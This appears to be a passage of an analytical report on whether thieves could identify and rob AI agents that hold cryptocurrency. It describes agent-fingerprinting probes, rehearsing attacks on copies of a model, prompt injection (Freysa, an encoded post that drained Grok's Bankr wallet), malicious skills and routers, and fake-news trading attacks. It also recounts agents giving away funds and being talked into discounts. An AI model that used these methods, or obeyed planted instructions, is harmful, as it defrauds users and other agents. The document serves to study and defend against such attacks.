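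The study counted an address as a bot if software had sent at least one transaction from it without human oversight. This definition includes the wallets that large exchanges use to handle customers' deposits, and those exchanges can afford lawyers and investigators. A thief can therefore infer very little from automation alone about whether the victim has recourse.

Transaction records can also show what kind of work a bot does. *Demystifying Solana Bots* (2026) grouped bot addresses on the Solana blockchain by where they traded, which tokens they used and where they sent money. One group made over 80 per cent of its transactions in and around Pump.fun, a platform for launching and trading new tokens. But bots of the same kind would fall into the same group whether they were run by one person, several people or nobody.

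A website operator has more information to work with. Fayolle and Laperdrix (2026), in *On the Internet, Nobody Knows You're an LLM Bot*, had six web agents visit their own sites and could tell all six from humans and from one another by their network traffic and browser settings. Features meant to hide the automation often made it easier to detect. *Proof-of-Agentness* (2026) recorded humans, scripted bots and language-model agents on a test shopping site. All four of its classifiers recognised all 24 human visits in the test, and their only mistakes were between bots and agents. With a sample this small, a classifier that misjudged 12 per cent of humans would still get all 24 right about one time in twenty.

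### Which language model does it run on?

A list of trades probably reveals little about the model. *When Agents Trade* (2025), a live trial on cryptocurrency and stock markets, found that the framework around a model affected trading results more than the choice of model did. To learn more, a thief would have to get the agent to read, write or click on something.

Palisade Research, an AI safety group, tested ways to detect AI agents among hackers. Reworr and Volkov (2024), in *LLM Agent Honeypot*, set up deliberately vulnerable servers and planted text on them telling any language model to run an odd command. An ordinary script would ignore the text. A human might obey it, but would need several seconds to read it and type, whereas the group's test agents typically replied within 1.7 seconds. In about three months the servers logged 8,130,731 hacking attempts, of which eight looked like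 possible AI agents. One attacker obeyed the planted text but often took more than 10 seconds between commands, so Reworr and Volkov suspected a human. They could not tell how many agents had read the text and ignored it.

Planted text has become less useful since then. Pasquini, Reworr and colleagues (2026), in *Say Shibboleth*, found it unreliable against leading models such as Claude Opus 5. It also alerts the agent to the trap. They instead built decoy services that give out passwords only after the agent has filled in plausible paperwork, such as a change request of at least 80 characters. Their software compares short runs of letters in the agent's writing with samples from known models. This comparison, combined with the model names that agents gave when asked, identified the right model out of 15 in 90 to 92 per cent of runs.

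The names agents gave were unreliable on their own, because about a third of runs included at least one false name. An agent running on Grok 4.6 identified itself 123 times in one run, using 41 different names in various spellings. When Pasquini and colleagues told agents to hide their identity, the names became useless, but writing style still helped identify the model. The researchers were studying attackers, but a thief posing as a supplier could ask customers for similar paperwork.

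*CAPTA* (Yan, Huang and Duan, 2026) describes an even simpler method. A website shows the agent what looks like a CAPTCHA, but the questions have no right answer. Software uses the answers to work out which model the agent is most likely running on. Asked 20 times to pick a colour of the rainbow, for example, GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5 chose blue every time, while DeepSeek V4 Flash and Qwen 3.7 Flash always chose red. Ten questions were enough to identify the right model out of 25 with 99.0 per cent accuracy. When asked directly what they were, the models answered correctly only 8 per cent of the time.

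The method also worked on complete agents. Yan and colleagues tested seven models in each of four popular agent programs, and identified the model with 94.1 per cent accuracy after one visit and 99.7 per cent after three. No agent refused the questions. First-visit accuracy was lowest for Claude Sonnet 5 in OpenClaw, at 67.1 per cent. OpenClaw warns its model not to trust outside content, and the warning seems to have changed the model's choices.

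Cost would not deter a thief. Yan and colleagues estimate that building the test took about $485 of model use in total and that adding a new model takes at most $17. The agent being tested pays for answering the questions, which costs 5 to 14 cents per identification.

These tests work best on agents that resemble the ones in the training data. *Known By Their Actions* (Lugoloobi, Marro et al., 2026) identified 14 models from the order and timing of their clicks, keypresses and scrolling, with an accuracy score of 96 per cent for the most recognisable model. But a classifier trained on agents using one harness (the program that connects a model to its tools) did little better than chance on agents using another. It was also poor at detecting models it had not been trained on. An ownerless agent that had spent years rewriting its own harness might therefore be harder to identify than an ordinary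 commercial one.

### Does anybody own it?

An agent whose owner has just died has the same model, harness and wallet as the day before, so it would get the same result on all of these tests. Its behaviour may drift later, as Hu and Fangting expect, but owned agents also change whenever their owners update them. A lack of change might be a better clue. If an agent still runs on a model that everyone else abandoned two years ago, perhaps nobody is maintaining it, although plenty of businesses neglect their software too.

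Payments to the owner might be more revealing. Hu and Fangting imagine an agent that sends its owner the surplus every Friday. If the transfers stopped, or kept arriving at an address that never spent anything, a thief might guess that the owner was gone. But the owner might be saving the money or might have told the agent to reinvest it. An agent that someone had released on purpose might never have paid anyone, so a thief would see no change.

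A thief can't reliably identify an ownerless agent from a public registry either. ERC-8004 is a standard for listing AI agents on Ethereum and compatible blockchains. As *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (2026) explains, each listing is a token that its owner can transfer, and the agent's payout address is the owner's address until someone changes it. The registry therefore shows an owner for every agent, but only as an address, and the person behind that address may be dead. If an ownerless agent registered itself, its own address would appear as both owner and payout address, as a human's would by default.

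Another possible giveaway is silence after a theft. An owner might complain publicly, ask an exchange to freeze the money or send the thief a threat, as Yakira did after losing his bots' funds. An ownerless agent might do none of this, but many human victims never report their losses either. Suppose that 1 per cent of agents are ownerless and always stay silent, and that 70 per cent of robbed owners also stay silent. Silence would then raise the chance that a victim was ownerless from 1 per cent to only 1.4 per cent. The thief also learns this only after the first robbery. A thief could steal a few dollars as a test and come back for the rest, but an owner might stay silent because they hadn't noticed so small a loss, and the agent might notice it and move its money.

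A thief could also ask the trader whether it has an owner. Some agents would probably answer truthfully, but a fraudster's agent has good reason to look helpless, and the agents that already beg for money in public tend to have someone running them.

Nobody can yet train a classifier to recognise ownerless agents, as researchers have done for models. Training one would require a collection of agents known to have no owner, and no such agent has been confirmed.

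### Most of the agents a test flagged would have owners

Suppose that a thief did have a good test. For illustration, suppose also that 100 of 10,000 agents are ownerless, and that the test catches 90 per cent of these and wrongly flags 10 per cent of the other 9,900. It would flag 90 ownerless agents and 990 owned ones. Only about 8 per cent of the flagged agents would be ownerless, so a thief who robbed them all would rob eleven owned agents for each ownerless one.

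The result depends heavily on the assumptions. If the test wrongly flagged only 1 per cent of owned agents, about 48 per cent of flagged agents would be ownerless. If 10 per cent of all agents were ownerless and the original test were used, the share would be 50 per cent.

The true share of ownerless agents today is probably far below 1 per cent. *What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production* (2026) reports that a platform called DX Terminal Pro ran 3,505 trading agents for 21 days in early 2026. All of them ran on the same language model and traded users' real money. A thief who correctly recognised all 3,505 as language-model agents would still not have known which of them, if any, lacked an owner. When targets are rare, even an excellent test can raise more false alarms than it finds targets. If a test had wrongly flagged just one in every 100,000 hacking attempts on Palisade's servers,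 it would have raised about 81 false alarms, ten times the number of possible AI agents that Reworr and Volkov found there.

### When would a predator care?

False alarms matter only to a predator who has something to fear from owners. Let *T* be the amount a thief expects to take, *P* the expected penalty for robbing an owned agent (the chance of punishment multiplied by its cost to the thief), and *s* the share of targets that are ownerless. If robbing an ownerless agent carries no penalty, and ignoring the cost of the attempt, robbery pays on average when

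*T* > (1 − *s*) × *P*

Suppose a wallet holds $200. If the expected penalty for robbing an agent with an owner is $50, robbing any agent is profitable and the test is hardly worth running. It raises *s*, the ownerless share of targets, from 1 to about 8 per cent, which lowers the average penalty from $49.50 to about $46. If the expected penalty is $500, robbery is profitable only when more than 60 per cent of targets are ownerless, so a list that is 8 per cent ownerless is no use. The test changes the thief's decision only if the expected penalty is between about $202 and $218.

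Small thefts of cryptocurrency seldom lead to a conviction, so many predators are probably closer to the $50 case. They have little reason to care who owns a wallet, and would rob ownerless agents at about the same rate as owned agents that are equally exposed. They would start to seek out ownerless agents if police became much better at catching people who robbed owned ones, or if the wallets were large enough for owners to hire investigators. Predators would then also need a much better test than the one in the example.

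Decoys make a list of flagged agents even less attractive to thieves. Security researchers who wanted to catch thieves would make their decoys look unprotected, so decoys might be more common among agents that seem ownerless than among agents in general. An AI thief could learn to avoid some of them. Pasquini and colleagues cite an AI hacking tool that identified well-known decoy systems 97 per cent of the time when its instructions listed the telltale signs, and 19 per cent of the time when they did not. A custom-built decoy might have none of those signs.

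### Rehearsing against a copy

A thief who identifies an agent's model can practise on a copy of it, even if the agent has an owner. Anyone can rent most commercial models or download an open one. The thief connects the copy to a similar harness, gives it a dummy wallet and tries different messages until one persuades it to sign a payment. Failed attempts take little computation and never reach the real agent, which might have become suspicious or blocked the sender. Lugoloobi and colleagues point out that an attacker who knows the model can also start from published tricks that have worked on it. Once a message works, the thief can try it on every agent that uses the same model.

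People do not face quite this risk, because a fraudster can practise on other people but not on an exact copy of the intended victim's mind.

It is less clear how well a rehearsal would carry over to the real agent. Yan and colleagues tested only identification, not later attacks. A thief's copy would have the same model but not the agent's memory, private instructions or spending limits, and the apparent effect of OpenClaw's warning suggests that different instructions can change what a model does. The thief could find out some of what the copy lacks. Pasquini and colleagues identified the right harness out of four in 92 per cent of runs, partly by leaving a request unanswered and timing how long the agent's software waited before giving up. *Who Is Behind the Harness?* (2026) identified the model behind coding agents by giving them small programming jobs and recording how they handled a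 failed test, which a thief could also do by hiring the agent.

An agent could make it harder for a thief to rehearse an attack by having one model talk to strangers and another approve payments, or by using a simple program to enforce a daily spending limit that no message could change. An ownerless agent could adopt these defences as easily as an owned one. But if a thief found a message that worked, an ownerless agent would have to discover the weakness by itself, because it has no owner who might hear about the attack and fix it.

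### Would identifiers help or hurt?

This uncertainty would disappear if agents had to declare whether they had an owner. Dean Ball, who writes Hyperdimensional, proposes giving every agent a permanent identifier, like a Social Security number. If an agent acted for a person, the other parties to a deal could see who owned it. Self-sovereign agents would have identifiers that were not linked to any human. Those that committed crimes would be blacklisted and have their assets frozen, while law-abiding ones could trade freely, with some exceptions such as buying property. Ball opposes an outright ban on self-sovereign agents because agents that could not work legally would have more reason to turn to crime. He acknowledges that nobody is close to building the system.

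An identifier of this kind would give a thief a free and accurate test in place of an unreliable one. Ball also suggests that the identifier might name the agent's model family, so that one model's crimes would count against all agents of that kind. A thief would then know which model to rehearse against.

On the other hand, an agent with an accepted identifier might be able to open an exchange account or find customers who would otherwise refuse to deal with it. If the thief were a registered agent, the victim could report it and perhaps get it blacklisted. A human thief would have less to fear, since Ball proposes no way for a robbed agent to recover its money. Registration would therefore protect ownerless agents mainly from one another, unless lawmakers added a right to complain.

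A different design might keep more of the benefit by letting an agent prove that it was registered and not on the blacklist without revealing whether it had an owner. Ball wants something similar for people, who would be able to prove online that they are human without revealing who they are. But hiding ownership would weaken one of Ball's main aims, which is to let people see who is responsible for the agent they are dealing with.

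Agents might also refuse to register. Gong (2026) observes in *Agent-to-Agent Finance* that software can already trade on decentralised exchanges without opening an account, so an agent could go on earning there with no identifier. But if nearly every owned agent had registered, the lack of an identifier would suggest to thieves that an agent was ownerless. An ownerless agent could instead register a fake owner, using hired people as stand-ins, as Hu and Fangting imagine. Thieves who trusted the registry and feared owners would then leave that agent alone.

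## How have AI agents lost money so far?

Nobody has documented a theft from an ownerless agent, so the known losses all come from agents with people or companies behind them. Five cases between 2024 and 2026 have enough public detail to follow. In one, the organisers invited people to take the money. In another, the agent gave it away by mistake, and in a third, the customers were mostly employees of the company that ran the test. Only the other two look much like the thefts that the easy-prey argument predicts.

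### Talking an agent into paying

Freysa was a chatbot that guarded a pot of cryptocurrency, and people paid to try to persuade it to hand the pot over. Willison's *0xfreysa/agent* describes it as in effect a prompt injection contest with a cash prize. The organisers opened the game on November 22, 2024, and published the chatbot's code and instructions. According to The Block's *Human player outwits Freysa AI agent in $47,000 crypto challenge*, the first message cost $10, each later one cost 0.78 per cent more than the one before, and 70 per cent of the fees went into the pot. One player appealed to Freysa's supposed higher purpose and failed. The winner misled it about what its payment function was for, and it paid out $47,316.05.

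It took 482 messages from 195 people to win the prize. At the advertised prices, those messages would have cost about $53,000, or $110 each on average, so the players as a group probably paid more than the prize was worth. The game is a poor guide to the cost of attacking an ordinary agent, because an attacker would not have to pay for every failed attempt and could rehearse on a copy of the model first. It does show that a determined crowd could defeat a 2024 model whose main job was to guard the money.

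### A break-in or a trick?

On March 18, 2025, AIXBT, an AI agent that posts commentary on cryptocurrency markets, sent about 55 ether, worth roughly $100,000, to a stranger. The Block's *AI crypto bot AIXBT lost $100,000 worth of ETH* (2025) reports that the ether came from a "simulation wallet" used for model portfolios, though the wallet held real money.

Accounts of how this happened conflict. Protos' *‘AI’ crypto trading agent, aixbt, hacked for $100K* quotes a post in which the agent wrote that it "got baited" into sending the money. The agent's maintainer, known as 0rxbt, denied that anyone had tricked it and said that an intruder got into a private control panel and queued two malicious replies, which led to the transfer.

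Both accounts could be partly true, since an agent that acted on two planted replies might well describe itself as baited. But neither is very reliable. The agent put the loss at 30 ether, a little over half the real amount. The maintainer had a reason to play down any weakness in the agent, because a token tied to it had fallen by more than 21 per cent that day. The Block found no detailed technical explanation at the time.

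How the thief emptied the wallet matters for an ownerless agent. Anyone on the internet could have tried it if posts alone were enough. If the thief needed the control panel, the weak point was a tool built for the agent's human staff, and an agent without staff might not have one. It would still have an account with its hosting company, and someone who broke into that could do as much damage.

### Instructions passed from one system to another

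In the Grok case, one AI system wrote the payment order and another carried it out. Grok, xAI's chatbot, answers public posts on the social network X. Bankr lets people trade cryptocurrency by messaging a bot. It automatically creates a wallet for any X account that interacts with it, and it had created one for Grok. By May 2026 this wallet held at least 3 billion units of DRB, a little-known token on Base, a network built on Ethereum.

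BeInCrypto's *How AI Was Tricked Into Stealing $150,000 From Grok Wallet* reports that on May 4 an attacker gave Grok's wallet a membership token that unlocked more powerful transfers, then posted a message in code. Grok decoded the message in a public reply, and Bankr's bot treated the reply as an order to pay. The bot sent all 3 billion tokens to the attacker. CryptoSlate's *Grok’s crypto wallet was just exploited by a tweet* puts their value at $155,000 to $200,000.

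Grok had decoded a puzzle for a stranger, which was harmless in itself. The loss happened because Bankr's bot treated Grok's replies as authorization to spend money. An earlier version of the bot had ignored Grok's replies to prevent this kind of attack, but Bankr's developers left the block out when they rewrote the software.

The thief never needed the wallet's key, so sealing the key inside a chip would have made no difference. But if a simple program had capped transfers at $1,000 a day, the attacker would have got only $1,000 before someone had a chance to notice. CryptoSlate notes that Bankr's documentation describes several such controls, including a list of approved recipients. But Bankr's founder said that nobody at xAI administered the wallet, so probably no one was responsible for turning them on. This makes Grok's wallet the closest of the five to an ownerless one.

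### Customers who haggle

An agent can also lose money on sales it agrees to. In early 2025 Anthropic and Andon Labs, a company that tests AI systems, had a Claude model run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. Staff ordered by chat message, and many immediately tried to make the model misbehave.

Customers' attempts to exploit the model running the shop often succeeded. Anthropic reports that the model handed out numerous discount codes and gave away goods ranging from a bag of crisps to a tungsten cube. It offered Anthropic employees 25 per cent off although they made up nearly all its customers. When one of them pointed this out, the model announced an end to discount codes, then brought them back within days. The shop's value fell most when the model bought a large batch of metal cubes and priced them below cost. For a time the model also told customers to pay into an account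 that did not exist.

None of the bargaining was theft, and a human shopkeeper who agreed to the same prices could not have gone to the police either. A rogue agent's lack of legal recourse therefore makes no difference to this kind of loss, but an agent that earns only a small surplus from honest work could still go broke from it.

The shop did much better in its second phase, and weeks with a loss largely disappeared, according to Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025). Newer models ran the shop and could always see what each item had cost. They could also collect payment before ordering, and had to check prices and delivery times before making an offer.

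Anthropic also added a second agent as a manager, partly to stop the giveaways. Discounts fell by about 80 per cent and free items by half. But refunds tripled, store credits doubled, and the manager approved requests for lenient treatment about eight times as often as it refused them. The manager ran on the same model as the shopkeeper and had many of the same blind spots. An agent that uses a second model to check its payments would probably do better with one different from its own.

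It is hard to tell how much of the improvement came from better defences because, by Anthropic's own account, its staff had begun to tire of pressing for discounts and moved on to other tricks. Some tried to buy gold bars below the market price. One employee claimed, without evidence, that his whole part of the organisation had voted for a particular name for the manager. The shopkeeper accepted this and eventually announced that a human colleague had been elected chief executive, and the people running the experiment had to retake control. *Wall Street Journal* reporters tested the system in their own newsroom and found further ways to get free goods.

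The manager and shopkeeper were also ready to sign a contract fixing the future price of onions, until an employee told them that US law forbids it. An ownerless agent would have no overseers to correct mistakes like these. But few real customers would spend months trying to outwit a shop for fun. In April 2026, Andon Labs opened a public shop in San Francisco with an AI manager and a starting budget of $100,000, which may give a better idea of how ordinary customers behave.

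### The agent's own mistake

The largest of the five losses, on paper, involved no attacker. In February 2026 a software developer gave an agent called Lobstar Wilde a wallet holding $50,000 and an account on X. Strangers launched a token in the agent's name, gave it 5 per cent of the supply, and arranged for the agent's wallet to receive fees from every trade.

In *My lobster lost $450,000 this weekend*, the developer, pashpashpash, explains that the agent had formed a habit of buying a few hundred dollars' worth of the token and sending it to people who begged for money online. Then a software error stopped its working session from loading. He started a new session and told the agent to catch up by reading its old conversations. The agent picked up the habit again from these, but did not learn that it already held 52 million tokens.

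The next person asked for 4 SOL, about $320, for an uncle's medical treatment. The agent bought roughly $300 worth of tokens and only then checked its balance. It mistook everything in the wallet for the tokens it had just bought and sent it all.

Finance Magnates' *AI Crypto Bot “Accidentally” Drops 52 Million Memecoin, Flooding an X Wallet* gives a different cause, a misplaced decimal point that turned 52,439 tokens into 52,439,000. That would also fit the numbers, because 52,439 tokens were worth a few hundred dollars. The developer's explanation seems more likely, because he could read the agent's records and used them to trace the failure in detail.

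Either way, a better memory or a transfer limit would have prevented the loss, but a police force would not have. After the crash, Lobstar Wilde did nothing for more than six hours, until its owner noticed and restarted it. Without an owner or a separate program to restart it, the agent could have stayed down permanently with its money untouched.

### Scam tokens and malicious add-ons

Criminals have also set traps for any agent that comes across them. Agents that run on OpenClaw can install skills, which are add-ons made of instructions and code, from an online marketplace called ClawHub. *Built on ClawHub, Spread on Moltbook* (Somalkar and Regalado, 2026) describes a skill that instructed agents to store their wallet keys in an unprotected file, buy a worthless token called BOB and send payments through the scammer's own server. The scammer posed as an agent to promote the skill on Moltbook,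 a social network for AI agents.

The campaign targeted agents with wallets, so it comes close to the predation described in the easy-prey argument. But there is no evidence that it made much money. The entire supply of BOB had a market value of about $2,400, and Somalkar and Regalado, who work for a company that sells security for AI agents, name no victim and give no total for the losses. SecurityWeek's *Autonomous AI Agents Provide New Class of Supply Chain Attack* reports that agents did install the add-on, at the wallet owners' expense, but gives no amounts either.

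Two audits suggest that about 2 per cent of add-ons are traps of this kind. SecurityWeek reports that the same company judged 71 of about 3,500 ClawHub add-ons overtly malicious. *ClawdPwned*, a separate audit, found 49 likely malicious add-ons among 2,556, including one that extracted wallet keys. An agent that installed ten add-ons at random would have about an 18 per cent chance of picking at least one malicious one. The risk would be lower for careful agents and might be higher for those that trusted recommendations on Moltbook.

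Most of these add-ons seem to have been aimed at people. Infosecurity Magazine's *Hundreds of Malicious Crypto Trading Add-Ons Found in Moltbot/OpenClaw* describes 386 that posed as trading tools and tried to get users to run commands that stole their passwords and wallet keys. One publisher's add-ons had almost 7,000 downloads, but that figure doesn't show how many wallets were emptied, and nobody has published a count. An ownerless agent that needed a trading tool might also install one.

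### Middlemen and hosting companies

An ownerless agent would have to trust whoever sells it computing. Many agents reach their language model through a router, a service that passes requests to several model providers and often charges less than they do. The router decrypts each request before sending it on. *The Proxy Knows Too Much* (2026) explains that the router's operator can therefore read any secret the agent sends and alter the commands that come back.

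Liu, Shou and colleagues (2026), in *Your Agent Is Mine*, tested how many operators abuse this position. They bought access to 28 routers and collected 400 free ones, then sent each a test agent's traffic containing planted passwords and keys. Nine routers inserted malicious commands, and two of these tried to avoid detection, one by behaving normally for the first 50 requests. Crosley, in *Your Agent Has a Middleman You Didn't Vet*, adds that 17 of the free routers led to someone using a planted Amazon cloud password, and that one led to the theft of ether from a planted wallet.

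The stolen ether was real, but the researchers had planted the key as bait, though some reports, such as Frances's *Researchers Warn Malicious AI Agent Routers Can Steal Crypto*, describe the theft as a loss from a researcher's live wallet. The experiment still shows that some sellers of cheap model access will steal from a customer given the chance. Only one of the 428 routers took the ether, so an agent that chose carefully could probably avoid the risk. But an agent short of money would be drawn to the cheapest sellers.

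A hosting company has even more power over an agent than a router does, because it controls the machine. If the agent's key is on an ordinary rented server, the company's staff can copy the disk and find the key. They can also take a month's payment in advance and then close the account. There is no known case of either, although Ånestrand's scenario includes a provider that sells a rogue AI's weights.

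A host would have some reason to steal from an agent. If it earned a profit of $10 a month from the agent, it would need 20 months to make what it could take at once from a $200 wallet. However, the host might not know whether anyone was responsible for the agent, and other customers might leave if they found out about the theft. A large company probably wouldn't take that risk for $200. A small anonymous host that accepts cryptocurrency and asks no questions has less to lose, and an ownerless agent could most easily use that kind of host.

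The agent could limit the damage by paying for short periods and keeping its key on separate hardware. Sealed hardware can also protect traffic through a router. In the design from *The Proxy Knows Too Much*, messages are readable only inside a sealed part of the chip, and the customer can verify this from outside. In tests, the design blocked all four attacks tried and added little delay. But the router's operator has to install it, which a dishonest operator would not do.

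People an agent hires can cheat it too. Lobstar Wilde offered strangers $500 each for small outdoor tasks, such as sitting at the Lincoln Memorial for half an hour without a phone. It rejected three people who had faked their evidence with AI-generated images and search results. Few such attempts to get paid by an agent without doing the work have been recorded. The owner's account would not include any fakes that fooled the agent.

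### How much came back?

| Case | Who stood behind the agent | Amount | Route | Recovered | By whom |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freysa, November 2024 | The game's organisers | About $47,000 | Persuasion, which the game invited | Nothing, since it was a prize | Nobody |
| AIXBT, March 2025 | A maintainer and team | About 55 ether ($100,000) | Control panel, according to the maintainer; the agent wrote that it was baited | None reported | Nobody |
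| Project Vend, 2025 | Anthropic and Andon Labs | No total published | Bargaining and bad pricing | Not applicable; later weeks mostly made a profit | Nobody |
| Lobstar Wilde, February 2026 | Its developer | $250,000–450,000 on paper; about $40,000 when sold | The agent's own error | Nothing returned, but the wallet refilled to over $300,000 | Traders, through fees |
| Grok, May 2026 | No administrator at xAI; Bankr ran the payment bot | $155,000–200,000 | Planted instructions | About 80 per cent | Returned to Bankr, after token holders identified the taker by their own account |

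The Grok recovery was far better than is usual for stolen cryptocurrency. Bankr's founder announced that 80 per cent of the funds had been returned and that the rest would be discussed with the token's community. The DRB Task Force, a group from that community, disputed this account. According to BeInCrypto, the group claims that the attacker offered to return the money only after the community had obtained his personal details.

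The attacker's behaviour fits the group's account. Within minutes, he moved the tokens to a second wallet, sold them and deleted his X profile, which suggests he did not plan to return the money. If he keeps the remaining 20 per cent, he will still have made about $31,000 to $40,000. Some reports call this an informal reward for finding a security flaw, but the DRB Task Force calls the whole incident theft.

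No court or police force seems to have played a part, so in principle the same thing could happen for an ownerless agent. But the people who tracked down the attacker held DRB, and his sale of 3 billion tokens threatened its price. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1556* lists DRB holders among those harmed. If an agent kept its savings in a dollar stablecoin such as USDC, other holders would have no such reason to help, because stealing a few hundred USDC wouldn't affect its price. The attacker was also easy to trace because he had used a public social media account, and a more careful thief might have kept everything.

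Lobstar Wilde's wallet refilled from trading fees. The man who received the tokens gave none back, but people mocked the agent's mistake online, the mockery drew traders to its token, and every trade paid a fee into its wallet. HodlFM reports that the token's total market value fell to about $600,000 and then rebounded to more than $8 million. The developer writes that the wallet held over $300,000 by the end of the day.

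That figure comes from the developer, who does not say how much of it is in tokens and how much is in more dependable money. The new money came from speculators, not from the man who had received the tokens. An agent can't count on publicity to make up its losses each time, and one hiding from the authorities would not want the attention.

### What the tokens were really worth

The two largest losses look bigger than they were because both agents held tokens that few people traded. Such tokens often trade against an automated pool that contains some of the token and some ordinary cryptocurrency. Each sale lowers the price for the next one. In the most common design, and ignoring fees, the seller receives

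proceeds = *V* × *L* / (*L* + *V*)

where *V* is the value of the tokens at the price before the sale and *L* is the value of the ordinary cryptocurrency in the pool. The proceeds can never exceed *L*, however large *V* is. If the pool holds $50,000, someone who sells tokens worth $450,000 on paper gets only $45,000.

The man who received Lobstar Wilde's tokens reportedly sold them for about $40,000, which is 9 per cent of the developer's estimate of their value. The agent could not have sold them all at once for much more. It had also received nearly all of them as a gift, so it did not lose months of earnings. A thief or fraudster would also have to consider how much a wallet's tokens would sell for. A wallet that appears to hold $10,000 in an obscure token may be a poorer target than one with $2,000 in USDC.

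### Nobody counts the agents that were never robbed

These five cases are not enough to calculate a loss rate, which also depends on how many agents had wallets and how many thefts went unreported. Only two of the cases, AIXBT and Grok, involved a hostile outsider taking money uninvited, and both happened within a period of about 18 months. If 1,000 similar wallets existed throughout that period and there were no other thefts, thieves emptied about 0.01 per cent of them a month. If there were only 50 such wallets and nine in ten thefts went unreported, the rate was about 2 per cent a month. The public record does not rule out either rate, although they differ by a factor of 200.

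Lists of incidents are not much help. OECD's *AI Bot Freysa Manipulated to Transfer $47K Prize Pool* records the Freysa payout as a realised financial loss, although the organisers had put up the money for someone to win. The lists also rely on news coverage, and reporters are more likely to write about a well-known chatbot that loses $150,000 than about an unknown agent that loses $200.

The agents in the news were also unusual targets. AIXBT, Grok and Lobstar Wilde had large public followings, answered messages from strangers, and had wallets whose contents anyone could look up. A quiet agent with a few hundred dollars would attract much less individual attention, and would be more likely to lose its money to a malicious add-on or a dishonest router, which can steal from any number of customers without singling them out. Less is known about these losses than about any others.

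In most of these cases people also fixed the problem. AIXBT's team moved its keys and changed servers, Bankr restored the missing block, and Anthropic rewrote its shopkeeper's instructions. If an ownerless agent misjudged how it had lost its money, the same thief could steal from it again once it had earned more.

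## Could other AI systems rob agents cheaply?

A human thief who spent two working days on each victim would earn very little from $200 wallets, but an AI system that could do the same work for a couple of dollars might rob thousands of them. Researchers have tested how easily outsiders can mislead agents that handle money, and how much it costs an AI system to steal from software. Agents are often easy to mislead, but the thief does not always profit from their mistakes. Cheap theft also seems to depend on finding one trick that works on many agents.

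### Agents that trade on false information

Yan, Mei and colleagues (2025), in *TradeTrap*, gave trading agents $5,000 each and replayed a month of real prices for about 100 large US stocks. One kind of agent chose its own tools and steps, while another followed a fixed sequence. The researchers interfered with one part of an agent at a time. The flexible agent made 11.59 per cent with genuine news and 5.26 per cent with fake news. Without a news feed, it made 7.81 per cent when left alone, 0.89 per cent when the researchers reversed key signals in its instructions, and 1.88 per cent when they added false trades to its records.

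The largest loss came when the researchers gave the fixed-sequence agent a false account balance. The balance always showed that the agent held a certain stock, so it kept selling. The test allowed short selling, which means selling borrowed shares and losing money if the price rises. The price rose, and the agent ended the month with $1,929. A similar false balance showed the flexible agent holding none of a stock, so it kept buying and made 9.83 per cent because the stock went up.

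A stranger could plant fake news, but changing an agent's records or instructions usually requires access to its machine. A thief with that access could probably take the wallet key instead. The most damaging results in this experiment are therefore weak evidence of what an outsider could steal.

Na, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Poisoning Agentic Alpha*, separated attacks through public websites from attacks that needed inside access. They tested teams of language models that traded bitcoin and four large US stocks, using price records from 61 trading days in early 2026. An attack counted as successful if it changed the day's decision to the one the attacker wanted. With GPT-4.1 making the decisions, replacing a tenth of the news articles with fabrications succeeded about 20 per cent of the time, and hiding instructions in a tenth of the social media posts succeeded 24 to 30 per cent of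 the time. An attacker with inside access, who could write directly into the final decision-maker's input, succeeded more than 95 per cent of the time.

Most of the changed decisions cost little. On a $100,000 portfolio, an attempt with hidden instructions lowered the final balance by $30 on average, and an attempt with fake news raised it by $4. For both attacks, the median successful attempt did not change the balance. Attacks that continued throughout the period did more harm. One team, which decided by majority vote, beat a simple buy-and-hold strategy by about 12 percentage points without an attack, but only matched it when fed fake news. An agent that relied on trading profits to pay its expenses could run out of money this way, even if nobody stole from its wallet.

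### How a predator collects the money

To profit from an agent's bad trade, a thief must hold something whose price the trade will move. This is easier with an obscure token than with Microsoft shares, where the thief would not receive the money the agent loses.

*Resisting Manipulative Bots in Meme Coin Copy Trading* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that already works on people. Copy traders use software to repeat the trades of wallets with a record of profits. A manipulator who controls such a wallet funds several new wallets, launches a coin and has the new wallets buy it at once, so that demand appears to come from strangers. The copy traders' software then buys the coin and pushes up the price, and the manipulator sells to them. Luo and colleagues model this as a nearly zero-sum game, in which the manipulator profits at the copy traders' expense.

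An agent that copied successful wallets would be exposed to the same scheme, but could learn to avoid it. Luo and colleagues built a team of language models that judged the coin, the wallet and the timing before copying a trade. On historical data from 6,000 coins, they estimated an average return of 3 per cent per investment after trading costs. They did not test the system against manipulators who knew how it worked.

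A predator can also profit from a larger market if enough agents react in the same way. In *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?*, Wang and Saxena (2026) gave three models a position of 300 shares and an unsourced headline about an accounting investigation. DeepSeek V4 Flash and Gemini 3.5 Flash sold every time, and GPT-5.6 Luna sold 77 per cent of the time. When they sold, they nearly always sold the whole position.

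The researchers then put agents that behaved like these models into a simulated market. With 100 DeepSeek agents, the fake headline caused a crash of at least 5 per cent in 2 per cent of runs. The share of runs with such a crash rose to 92 per cent with 200 agents and 100 per cent with 300. An attacker who had shorted the stock beforehand would have profited without breaking into any agent. Each simulated agent held about $30,000 in shares, so agents with $200 each could not move a market that large. A few hundred of them might still move the price of an obscure token.

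The attack failed completely when agents waited for a second source to confirm the headline. GPT-5.6 Luna sometimes showed similar caution without being told to. Wang and Saxena replayed two famous hoaxes, a tweet from a news agency's hacked account and a false report of an explosion at the Pentagon. Luna held its shares in 318 of 324 decisions, usually noting that the report needed confirmation, while the other two models mostly sold.

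### Agents that pay the wrong seller

A dishonest seller can profit more directly, because the agent itself sends the payment. *Magentic Marketplace* (2025) describes a market simulated by Microsoft researchers, in which agents ordered restaurant meals and hired contractors. Some businesses added fake awards, invented reviews, scare stories about competitors or hidden instructions to their descriptions.

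Manipulation had almost no effect on Claude Sonnet 4.5. GPT-4o and two small open models, GPT-OSS-20b and Qwen3-4B, were much easier to manipulate, and hidden instructions often redirected all their payments to the dishonest business. Fake awards and reviews also worked on the two open models. An ownerless agent that chose a small model to save money might therefore lose more to fraud than it saved.

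Even the models that resisted manipulation tended to accept the first offer they received, doing so 60 to 100 per cent of the time depending on the model and the type of business. A fraudster might therefore need only a plausible offer and a fast reply. The experiment did not include sellers who took payment and delivered nothing, but real agents already trade without protection against this. Mao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, cite an unaudited figure of more than $3 million in payments between agents on one platform, with no one holding the money until delivery or checking the work.

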